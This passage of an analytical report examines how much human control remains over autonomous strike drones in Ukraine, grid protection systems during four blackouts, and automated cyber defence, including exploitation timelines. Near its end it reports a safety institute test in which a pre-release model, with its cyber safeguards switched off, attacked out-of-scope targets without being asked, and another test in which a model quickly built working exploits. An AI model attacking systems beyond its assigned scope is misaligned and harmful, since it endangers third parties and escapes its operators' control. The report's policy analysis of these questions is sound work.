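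Such a drone is an autonomous weapon system in the usual sense if nobody confirms the target before it dives, but it is unclear how often anybody does. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps said that his unit sends drones out in "hunting mode" and uses both AI tools and the operator to select targets. The Hornet appears to stay in contact through a radio network boosted by Starlink satellites, according to Trench Art's *Ukraine Has A Truck-Hunting A.I. Drone* (2026), so an operator may be able to watch and intervene.

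Ukraine says that a human must make any decision to strike (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, Reuters). If choosing a grid square and a type of vehicle counts as that decision, the rule would allow a drone to choose which vehicle of that type to hit.

Two reports of greater autonomy are weakly supported. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described a Russian drone that selects its own targets and can strike without approval. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in small test groups, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

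The other report concerns a 2024 Ukrainian test that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company, described in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they found, and killed two Russian soldiers. The summary calls his statement a confirmation, but he was describing his own product. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that he also said the drones had no video feed or other connection, so it is unclear how anyone knew whom they had killed. His company has not repeated the test, and Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

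### How common the software is, and how well it works

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). In June 2025, however, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side had yet used such drones at scale.

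Use has since grown. By November 2025 Ukraine had dozens of lock-on systems, some installed in thousands of drones, and the Kyiv Independent called last-mile targeting "fairly standard issue" on FPVs. Axe dates large-scale use on FPVs to 2025 and on mid-range drones to 2026 (*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, 2026). The defence ministry counted more than 70 AI and computer vision systems in use, according to LB.ua (*Ukrainian Defence Forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems*, 2026).

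An unnamed defence source told Janes, a defence intelligence company, that Ukraine had used over 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Rozouvan does not say how many of those followed a target that a pilot had picked. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, claims that drones now make 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), but this figure doesn't show how many of those drones use AI.

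The evidence on hit rates is weaker still. CSIS, drawing on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, reports that hit rates rise from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent with autonomous navigation. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, claims a rise from 20 to 80 per cent, based on preliminary results from one brigade that uses his products. An earlier report by The Christian Science Monitor gave 80 per cent only as a Ukrainian official's prediction. None of these sources describes an independent trial.

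The gain from AI also depends on a unit's hit rate without it, which the official put at 30 to 50 per cent for most units and as low as 10 per cent only for new pilots. By a rough estimate from Jajcay's figures, his team's hit rate would have risen from 43 to about 62 per cent if it had lost no drones to enemy jamming and the drones saved had hit as often as the rest. To reach 80 per cent, every sortie lost to jamming or interference would have to become a hit, or the software would also have to correct many of the pilots' mistakes. That is possible, because the software steers the drone as well as resisting jamming, but a competent team's hit rate would come closer to doubling than quadrupling.

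Even if accurate, a hit rate of 80 per cent would measure only how often drones reach the selected object, not how often that object was the right one or a lawful target. Bondar herself suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

### Keeping the pilot connected by cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable that carries video and commands as it flies. Jammers and hills can't block the signal, so the pilot can recheck the target and turn the drone away until the last moment. Russia adopted these drones well before Ukraine did, according to 1619 Education, and began using them in combat in mid-2024 without waiting for machine vision to mature.

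The cable limits the drone's range and adds weight. It can snag on obstacles, or tangle if the pilot circles a target or doubles back. Jajcay reports second-hand that a drone with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a comparable radio model in 2025, and that several pilots resisted using it. However, a cable drone can land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle. A cable can work against jamming in short-range attacks, but not for a Hornet flying 100 km or more.

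### Interceptors and closing speed

Interceptor drones, which ram attacking drones or explode beside them, leave the pilot much less time. Suppose an interceptor flies at 80 m/s and its camera picks up the attacker at 600 m. If it chases a propeller drone flying at 50 m/s, it closes at 30 m/s and the pilot has 20 seconds. A jet-powered drone flying at 120 m/s is too fast to chase, so the interceptor has to meet it head-on. They close at 200 m/s, leaving the pilot 3 seconds, and a two-second signal delay would use up most of that.

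These speeds are illustrative, but Russia is shifting to jet-powered drones. They made up about 70 per cent of the 96 strike drones in one Russian attack on 28 August 2026, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Attacking drones also manoeuvre to avoid interception, and software on the interceptor can respond without waiting for a signal.

Ukraine's Octopus interceptor does not need a person to approve each interception, according to *Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief opinion article that supports this use of autonomy. A mistaken interception cannot be undone, but one that destroys a friendly drone need not kill anyone. The argument for automatic fire is therefore stronger for interceptors than for drones that hunt vehicles, provided that commanders keep crewed aircraft out of the area.

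### The strain on crews

Russian units hunt Ukrainian drone crews, and The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its operators in a week. Many front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* said that soldiers who shelter underground are still "on edge the entire time".

Terminal guidance reduces the skill a pilot needs. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas Ukraine's basic pilot course takes about five weeks. The faster training helps a short-handed army, but it recreates the problem Bainbridge described, because a soldier who has learned only to lock on to a target will struggle to fly by hand when the lock fails.

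Analysts farther from the front have too many targets to review. Avengers, a Ukrainian system that searches video from drones and other cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Checking each for ten minutes would take about 50 people working full time, and a truck may have moved before anyone checks it. The Cipher Brief warns that people may approve the system's output without real checks.

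### After the last human decision

Human control may be sufficient if a person chooses the target before the link fails. A mortar crew cannot recall a shell either, and often cannot see what it is firing at. By that standard, a pilot who identifies a tank on video and then locks on has more control than many gunners.

How much can change after the link fails depends mainly on how far the drone is from the target at that moment. The table's figures are based on a stationary target and a person walking at 1.5 m/s.

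| Link fails at | Time to impact at 100 km/h | Time to impact at 200 km/h | How far a person can walk before the slower drone hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 11 seconds | 5 seconds | 16 m |
| 1 km | 36 seconds | 18 seconds | 54 m |
| 3 km | 108 seconds | 54 seconds | 162 m |

A soldier could raise his hands in eleven seconds, but the scene will usually have changed little since the pilot last saw it. In nearly two minutes, a civilian car could stop beside the target. A pilot who locks on early also relies on a worse picture. Mex, a Ukrainian pilot, told Reuters that his system can adjust to a car from 2 to 3 km away, while a Ukrainian developer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 m. An early lock protects better against jamming, but the pilot knows less about the target and goes longer without being able to correct anything.

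A drone chasing a moving target is less like a mortar shell, which lands near the point where the crew aimed it. ZIR, a Ukrainian guidance kit, can lock on to a target from 1 km away, steer a drone by itself for up to 3 km and hit vehicles moving at 64 km/h. A drone flying at 100 km/h would need 100 seconds to catch a truck moving at that speed from 1 km behind. By then the truck would have travelled about 1.8 km, perhaps from open country into a village.

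The software can also lose the target. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet drone locking on to an armoured vehicle, then veering off and striking a pile of debris. In a trial the Kyiv Independent describes, a reconnaissance drone photographed a practice car and passed the images to an attack drone. The attack drone found the car, but only after rain blurred its camera and sent it off course for some 20 minutes, in which time a great deal could have changed on a real road.

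Having the pilot choose the target before the radio link fails is adequate control when the pilot has clearly identified a military vehicle, the link fails within a few hundred metres of it, and civilians have left the area. It is much less convincing when the drone locks on from several kilometres away to a target on a road in use. Designers could add pre-authorised limits, such as a boundary the drone may not cross while following a target, and an automatic stop that crashes it on empty ground if it loses the lock. Breaking off every attack when the link fails would be safer still, but then any working jammer would protect its owner, and the army would gain nothing from the tracking software.

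A drone that searches for its own targets makes the problem worse, because it may attack a vehicle that no person has seen. A Hornet flying at 200 km/h takes half an hour to cover 100 km. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software can tell a tank from a person, but cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one.

### Does pressure make full autonomy inevitable?

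*Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) says the war is hastening full autonomy, and there is good evidence of movement in that direction. The Hornet can already automate more of an attack than an FPV with terminal guidance. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports that, according to Janes weapons expert Nick Brown, Ukraine can launch hundreds of drones towards an approximate area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto targets as they find them.

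Armies can counter jamming without letting software choose targets. Cables, relay drones, satellite links and frequency-hopping radios can keep the pilot connected, and terminal guidance covers the final stretch if they fail. The shortage of pilots is a stronger reason for autonomy. One person cannot fly a hundred drones by hand. Azhnyuk hopes full autonomy would multiply Ukraine's FPV force by a hundred, but he said mass deployment was still a long way off.

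Armies have military as well as ethical reasons to hold back from autonomy. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert said that an error on a 200 km flight could lead a drone to threaten friendly troops or civilians. Russian forces have also begun painting vehicles with high-contrast stripes to confuse image recognition, so an autonomous drone avoids relying on a vulnerable radio link but depends on software that is also vulnerable. Better cameras and chips may remove some of these obstacles. Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to drop its ban on autonomous targeting at the final stage. That would still be the government's choice, though it might agree under enough pressure.

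## Automatic protection and human operators in power grids

A protective relay opens a circuit breaker when its measurements cross a set limit, and it can disconnect a power station in about the time a person takes to blink. Nobody can stop it in that time, just as nobody can call off a drone whose link has failed. But operators can usually reconnect the equipment afterwards, so engineers let relays act without human approval long before control rooms had computers. Operators make the slower decisions, which take minutes. In four emergencies since 2003, those decisions depended on working alarms, secure control links and limits people had set beforehand.

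### Who acts at each timescale

Grid operators have to keep frequency and voltage close to set values. The set frequency is 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. Frequency falls when customers draw more power than generators supply. It is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, whereas voltage varies from place to place. Several layers of control respond to a disturbance, each slower than the one before.

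| Layer | Typical time | Action | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Disconnect faulty or endangered equipment | Limits and delays, long beforehand |
| Automatic load shedding | Within about a second of crossing a threshold | Cuts off blocks of customers | The thresholds, and which customers lose power first |
| Generation control | Seconds to minutes | Raises or lowers the output of power stations | How much spare capacity to hold |
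| Operators | Minutes to hours | Switch lines, change schedules, order load cuts | The action itself |

People are out of the loop for relays and automatic load shedding, although they set the limits in advance. They are on the loop for generation control, in which turbines respond to the frequency automatically and a central computer then sends them new targets every few seconds. They are in the loop when they manually switch a line or order load shedding.

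### Losing a tenth of the supply

When a large power station fails, the remaining generators keep spinning and give up some of their stored energy, which slows the fall in frequency. Engineers measure this store with the inertia constant, *H*. ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018), from the Texas grid operator, defines it as a machine's kinetic energy at normal speed divided by its power rating. A value of 4 seconds means that the spinning mass holds as much energy as the machine would produce in 4 seconds at full power. Just after a loss,

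*rate of fall ≈ share of supply lost × normal frequency / (2 × H)*

If a 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 10 per cent of its supply, the frequency falls at 0.1 × 50 / (2 × 4), or about 0.63 Hz a second. A drop of 1 Hz takes 1.6 seconds if nothing responds. The table shows the same calculation for other grids.

| Supply lost | *H* = 2 seconds | *H* = 4 seconds | *H* = 6 seconds |
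|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 1.6 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| 10 per cent | 0.8 seconds | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 20 per cent | 0.4 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

In continental Europe, automatic load shedding starts at 49 Hz. If the relays need 0.2 seconds to measure the frequency and the breakers need 0.1 seconds to open, the first customers in the 10 per cent example lose power 1.9 seconds after the failure, when the frequency is about 48.8 Hz. Without any response, the frequency would fall to 47.5 Hz within 4 seconds of the failure, and European generators may disconnect at that level to protect themselves. An operator could hardly read the alarm in that time, let alone choose which towns to cut off.

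Real grids do somewhat better than this, because turbines start to respond within seconds and some motors draw less power as they slow. But ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, notes that every kind of generation needs some time to change its output, so a faster fall in frequency leaves the grid less stable.

### August 2003: operators without alarms

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio across the northeastern United States and Ontario and cut off about 50 million people. The US-Canadian task force that investigated it found that alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working at 2:14 p.m. Nothing on the operators' screens showed the failure. Technicians restarted a server but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

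Starting at 3:05 p.m., three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected one after another, and each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring utilities called to report trouble, but for most of the next hour FirstEnergy's operators believed their system was sound because they had received no alarms. The regional coordinator could not correct them because an engineer there had switched off the automatic runs of its analysis software to fix a problem and forgotten to switch them back on.

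The operators had about an hour to act, and they could have reversed any action they took. The task force estimated that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have stopped the cascade, which eventually cut off 61,800 MW. At 4:06 p.m. a relay disconnected another major line, although it had no short circuit, because heavy current at low voltage produced the same readings as a distant fault. The blackout then spread within minutes.

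FirstEnergy's operators made an omission error, a form of automation bias in which people miss a problem because an automated system does not alert them. They had enough time to act, and a separate signal that the alarm software had stopped would have helped them more than another hour.

### December 2015: intruders at the controls

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened breakers at three Ukrainian distribution companies within about half an hour, and roughly 225,000 customers lost power. US government investigators who interviewed the companies' staff found that the intruders had obtained passwords for remote access, then operated the breakers with remote administration tools or the companies' own control software. At one company, operators watched the cursor move across the screen but could not take back control. The system required a human command to open each breaker, but it accepted commands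 from the intruders as well as from operators.

The intruders also corrupted the devices that linked the control rooms to the substations, so the operators could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. This restored power within several hours, but repairing the remote controls took months.

The operators had minutes at most to respond and no working way to do so. The outage could still be reversed because the breakers were intact and the companies had people who could reach them and knew how to operate them. A company that had cut its field crews after automating its substations would have recovered more slowly.

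### February 2021: minutes to spare in Texas

In February 2021 the Texas grid ran short of power slowly enough for people to act. Severe cold disabled gas wells, pipelines and power stations. Over two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was out of service, nearly half the state's record winter demand, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) by FERC, the federal energy regulator.

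Early on 15 February, the Texas grid's frequency fell below 59.4 Hz and stayed there for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Generators could disconnect after nine minutes at that level. ERCOT's operators ordered utilities to cut off customers in several steps, and the frequency recovered. NBC DFW, a Dallas television station, reported that ERCOT said the state had been 4 minutes and 37 seconds from a blackout that could have lasted months.

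That figure is the time left on the generators' nine-minute timers, and nobody knows whether the whole grid would have collapsed if they had run out. Automatic load shedding starts at 59.3 Hz in Texas, and the frequency stopped falling just above that. So for several minutes the timers were running but no automatic rule was cutting demand. The operators cut it themselves, which is good evidence for keeping people in the loop when a shortage develops over minutes. Engineers could also have had it cut automatically by setting a different threshold beforehand.

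ERCOT ordered a total of 20,000 MW of cuts, the largest manually controlled load shedding in US history, according to the federal findings quoted in American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) gives a higher total of 23,418 MW because it also counts cuts ordered by the operators of neighbouring grids.

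Utilities could reconnect every circuit, but they could not undo the harm the cold did while the power was off. Texas health officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from exposure. Some of the outages also cut power to gas facilities that supplied power stations, which made the shortage worse. An operator with minutes to act cannot check what every circuit feeds, so utilities needed an accurate list of critical customers before the storm.

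### April 2025: the Iberian collapse

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power in the first European blackout caused by high voltage. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final findings in March 2026. The panel's briefing on those findings, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), attributes the blackout to several interacting factors and assigns no legal responsibility.

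Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and does no useful work. Producing reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a long line produces reactive power when it carries little current and can absorb it when it carries a lot. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, and in Spain they did this by hand.

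#### Half an hour of manual control

Between 12:03 and 12:22, two episodes of oscillation disturbed the grid. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol, cutting exports from Spain to France and reconnecting lines inside Spain (10 according to Bialek, 11 according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026)). The oscillations died away, but each line now carried less current, so the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some reactors because the voltage dipped during the oscillations.

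These decisions took minutes, and the operators could reverse them. They also helped with the problem they were meant to solve. By 12:32 the voltage had settled within the permitted range, but only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in service.

#### The last 84 seconds

From 12:32:00 the voltage rose again. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less as their output fell, which pushed the voltage up. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate that they absorbed about 100 MVAr less reactive power. Small solar and wind units also dropped out. Then relays began to disconnect whole plants.

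| Time | Event | Seconds since the first large trip |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW | 0 |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz | 19 |
| 12:33:17–18 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces | 20–21 |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 22 |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current links to France and Morocco are open | 24 |
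| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops | 27 |

The Granada plants were absorbing 165 MVAr when they tripped. Their loss raised the voltage at other plants, whose relays then disconnected them too. According to *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026), the panel concluded that manual voltage control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically and continuously could have limited the rise.

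The automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Its designers had prepared it for a shortage of generation, the usual cause of falling frequency. This emergency was different, and nobody could stop the shedding in time. Bialek points out that disconnecting customers removed more reactive power absorption and further reduced the load on the lines, so the voltage rose again.

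#### Could people have acted earlier?

The operators had their best opportunity in the ten minutes between the end of the oscillations and 12:32, when they could have connected more reactors. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Bialek says that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. But the voltage was within limits at the time, and another oscillation might have pulled it down, so the operators had less reason to act than it seems now.

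The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued that its reactors and capacitors worked correctly and could not replace the dynamic control that the rules required power stations to provide. This argument is a good answer for the last seconds, but it does not explain why so much reactor capacity was idle at 12:32. After the panel published its findings, the company said it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). In April 2026, the Spanish regulator opened an investigation into the company and several power producers.

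Some of the most important decisions had been made years earlier. Portugal already required renewable plants to help control voltage automatically, but Spain did not. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, reports that Red Eléctrica had noticed the problem and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. It also quotes the panel's finding that much higher inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of the European grid. The frequency example above therefore describes a different danger from the one that caused this blackout.

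Accounts differ on how strongly the panel recommends automating reactor switching. Power Magazine reports that the panel says grid operators should automate it. Enlit reports that the panel recommends only analysing the question in detail and considering a common European approach.

### Disconnections that add up

Operators can usually reverse a needless trip, unlike a needless missile launch. But if a relay fails to trip, a transformer may burn out, and a large transformer can take a year or more to replace. Engineers therefore have good reason to set relays to trip readily. A trip also leaves the equipment in a known state, disconnected and without power, and crews have a procedure for returning it to service.

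This reasoning works for one piece of equipment at a time. A relay at a solar plant measures the voltage there, not conditions elsewhere on the grid, so it can correctly protect its own plant while endangering the next one. In Iberia, each trip made others more likely until the grid failed. Similar chain reactions can occur in other connected systems, such as financial markets.

However, the panel found that some Iberian plants had incorrectly set relays, which tripped below the voltage the plants were required to withstand or without the delay that lets a brief spike pass. Correct settings might not have prevented the blackout either. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, and some generators only had to stay connected up to that same level, so there was little or no margin between normal operation and disconnection.

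Albustami and colleagues simulated whether voltage controls could act before relays disconnected power plants. They assumed that the fastest devices respond in 20 milliseconds, a plant's own reactive power settings in 100 milliseconds, and a hand-switched reactor in 30 seconds. In one test grid, the sudden loss of a large customer pushed the voltage at a plant above its relay's limit. The relay was set to trip after 160 milliseconds. When no voltage control responded, the plant disconnected and nine more followed. When the plants together absorbed an extra 48 MVAr, the voltage fell back after 130 milliseconds, the relay reset, and every plant stayed connected.

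In 108 simulated events on four grids, such responses prevented all 1,363 trips that otherwise occurred within the two seconds studied. No reserve could help where the relay acted faster than the fastest control. The simulated relays reset as soon as the voltage fell below their limit, but many real relays reset only after it falls further, which can change the required reserve as much as the relay's delay does. Even so, the study shows that people can contribute to a loop that takes a fraction of a second by lengthening a relay's delay, if the equipment tolerates it, and by deciding where to hold fast reserves.

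### What AI does in control rooms

Most AI in control rooms is advisory. Utilities use machine learning to forecast demand and weather, and operators use the forecasts to decide how much spare capacity to schedule. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes decision-support systems that give operators real-time insights and recommendations. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, from OATI, a company that sells such software, promotes language models as a way to condense large streams of data into information operators can act on, and says they do not replace operators.

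A tool that summarises information could have helped FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 if its data had not come from the failed alarm system. However, it could also have left out a critical reading. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the US national laboratory NLR, lists "reluctance to simplify" among the habits that keep organisations reliable. A language model's summary of an emergency simplifies it, so operators still need direct access to the measurements.

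Direct control is different because the software changes the grid itself. Relays and generation control already do this, but they follow rules that engineers wrote and can test. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) lists a research project on real-time emergency control by deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions work well. Such a controller could in principle decide within a second which customers to cut off, based on conditions across the whole grid. Some commercial uses of AI, such as coordinating many home batteries, are also closer to control than forecasting is.

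Engineers can train a grid controller on simulated blackouts, but the simulation has to match the real grid. In Spain, many relays had settings that did not follow the rules, and operators could not see most solar systems smaller than 1 MW. A controller trained on the official settings would have learned to manage a grid that differed from the real one.

The Iberian collapse is also weak evidence that grids need AI in direct control. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel's remedies rely on technology that companies can already install. Software might have helped more in the minutes before the collapse. Albustami and Taha propose a tool that uses a physical model rather than machine learning to calculate whether the next likely event would trip plants before voltage controls respond. In simulations that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it identified the event that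 started the cascade. Nobody has yet shown that it would have warned Spanish operators in time with the data they had that day.

### Guidance for AI in operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the main official guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and turbines. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries.

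The guidance has four principles. Owners should understand the risks of AI, check that its use in a particular process is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. CISA highlights two risks. A model can drift, becoming less accurate as the process it describes changes over time. AI can also lead to safety procedures being bypassed. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

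The guidance is voluntary and covers every kind of infrastructure, so it sets no response times for grids. The human oversight it recommends suits software that gives advice on schedules or maintenance. When an action must finish within two seconds, people can oversee the software only by testing it beforehand, limiting what it may do and reviewing what it did.

Grid regulators have so far produced little that is more specific. In a March 2026 talk, Texas RE (2026), which monitors grid reliability in Texas, described AI as supporting human decisions, but the talk creates no obligations. Utility Dive (2026) reported that New York's regulators audited how utilities use AI and warned in September about a "growing dependency" on it. North American standards already require certified operators in the control room, whatever software they use, and the EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for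 some AI in electricity supply.

### Restoring power by hand

Human operators contribute most after a blackout, when they have hours to make decisions. After the Iberian blackout, they restored the grid partly with power from France and Morocco and partly with black-start plants, which can start without outside power. They then had to reconnect customers and generators in small steps, because an imbalance between supply and demand can bring down a partly restored grid.

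Portugal's grid was restored by 12:22 a.m. the next day and Spain's by about 4:00 a.m., but several attempts to restart regions from their own power plants did not succeed. Some black-start units failed to start, and solar generation that operators could not control destabilized the small restored areas. Voice communications failed at distribution companies and power stations, although the transmission operators' own systems kept working. In Ukraine, crews only had to close breakers on a grid that was otherwise still running.

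Bainbridge's warning that skills fade without use applies strongly to restarting a national grid, which an operator may never do in a career. Practice also reveals faulty equipment, which skill cannot make up for. The panel recommended realistic black-start tests and joint restoration exercises at least every three years, and communications that work for 24 hours without the public telephone network. These recommendations are voluntary, so national regulators have to decide whether to enforce them.

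## Automated cyber defence

Security software can cut a laptop off from a company's network in about a second, and a technician can reconnect it almost as easily. Like a relay that disconnects a power line, the software acts only on the defender's own equipment, and people can usually reverse what it does. Attacks are also too fast and numerous for people to approve every response. For these reasons, supporters of autonomy often treat network defence as their strongest case. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that when an attacker's software can exploit a flaw within minutes, waiting for a person to review the response can mean losing, while a mistake results in a compromised network rather than a destroyed building.

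The argument depends on which decision the defender has to make. A company usually has days to fix a newly published flaw, but may have only minutes to stop an intruder who is already inside.

### From disclosure to exploitation

When a software flaw becomes public, it normally receives an identifier called a CVE. Attackers can study the description, or compare the program before and after the fix, and then target machines that do not have the fix. Time to exploit is the time from the flaw's publication to the first known attack. It is negative for a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before anyone discloses it.

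The best-known measure is the Zero Day Clock, which Resilient Cyber credits to Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. The clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* gives a median of 771 days for flaws from 2018, 68 days for 2022, half a day for 2024 and zero for 2025.

Other measurements differ widely. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports an average of 44 days in 2025 from the security firm Flashpoint, while Critical Start's *Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* gives a mean of minus seven days. The security firm Rapid7 found an average of three days for serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, calculated a median of 242 days for 1,732 entries in the US government's catalogue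 of exploited flaws. That catalogue records when officials listed a flaw, which may be long after the first attack.

The clock's method exaggerates the fall. When the project audited its figures in May 2026, flaws from 2018 had had about eight years in which a late first attack could enter the data, while flaws from 2026 had had little more than four months. The effect can be large. Of Heaton's 1,732 flaws, 562 entered the catalogue no later than 30 days after publication. An analyst who stopped looking after 30 days would see only those 562 and find a median delay of between one and seven days instead of eight months, even though attackers had not changed what they did.

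The early figures have the opposite problem, because the government catalogue began only in November 2021 and attacks from 2018 may carry dates that are years too late. The clock fills some of these gaps with the publication dates of exploit code. In *Zero Day Clock*, jericho (2026), who works on a competing database, argues that the trend reflects skewed data more than anything else. He also points out that a CVE can appear after the real disclosure, which makes an ordinary flaw look like a zero-day. His database recorded 89 zero-days in 2024, compared with the clock's 320.

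The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of CVE publication depends less on how long analysts wait. The security firm VulnCheck put it at 23.6 per cent in 2024 and 28.96 per cent in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, and at 23.43 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Penligent's *Zero-Day Exploits Are Breaking Vulnerability Management*. These figures show that many attacks leave no time to patch, but not that the time available is falling steadily towards zero.

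All these times also cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers use. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) tracked each flaw for 90 days after publication and found detected exploitation for 0.6 per cent of flaws in Chinese products, about half the rate for products from large non-Chinese firms.

#### What the clock projects

The clock's forecasts of one hour and one minute are projections. In its February 2026 method, Zero Day Clock fitted an exponential curve to the yearly medians:

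*time to exploit = a × e^(−b × (year − 2018))*

The Cipher Brief reports a forecast interval of one hour for later in 2026 and one minute by 2028. The curve keeps falling because of its formula. The government catalogue records only dates, so it could not confirm a one-minute interval.

Even the current figure is unstable. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) gave an average of under 20 hours in April. The May guide gives a mean of 2.4 days for 2026, based on only 44 flaws. According to Strike's *1 minute*, the project revised its method after critics disputed the one-minute forecast. By September, Zero Day Clock's front page showed counts of published and exploited flaws, with a warning that its dates show when a catalogue listed a flaw, not when attacks began.

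Companies patch too slowly even if the longer estimates of attack times are right. Verizon's 2026 report put the median time to fix a flaw known to be under attack at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to The Hacker News' *N-day is Becoming N-Hour. Patching Faster Won't Save You* (2026). *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days. Automation could shorten both, but an hour of human approval is a small part of a 43-day delay. Companies also have to find the affected machines, test the fix and schedule downtime.

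### How AI changes the attacker's pace

In a laboratory test, Anthropic gave 18 security fixes for the Firefox browser to its Claude Mythos Preview model, which produced eight working exploits from them. The first took less than an hour, and the Firefox release containing the fix it was based on was still 18 days away, The Hacker News reports. The test shows how quickly an attacker could prepare, but an intrusion also requires choosing targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational role in only 8 per cent of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. People still chose the targets in the documented cases.

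The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in May 2026 that performance on its cyber tasks had risen above the earlier trend. The same analysis, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time, a measure from the research group METR. At that rate, this length would increase about sevenfold in a year.

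In September AISI reported simulated tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model attacked out-of-scope targets, without being asked to, through software those targets relied on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs. The comparison reflects the models' tendencies as well as their abilities. None of these measurements shows how fast a real attack would be. A model that can finish longer tasks mainly lets an attacker run more intrusions at once with fewer skilled people.

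### From intrusion to response

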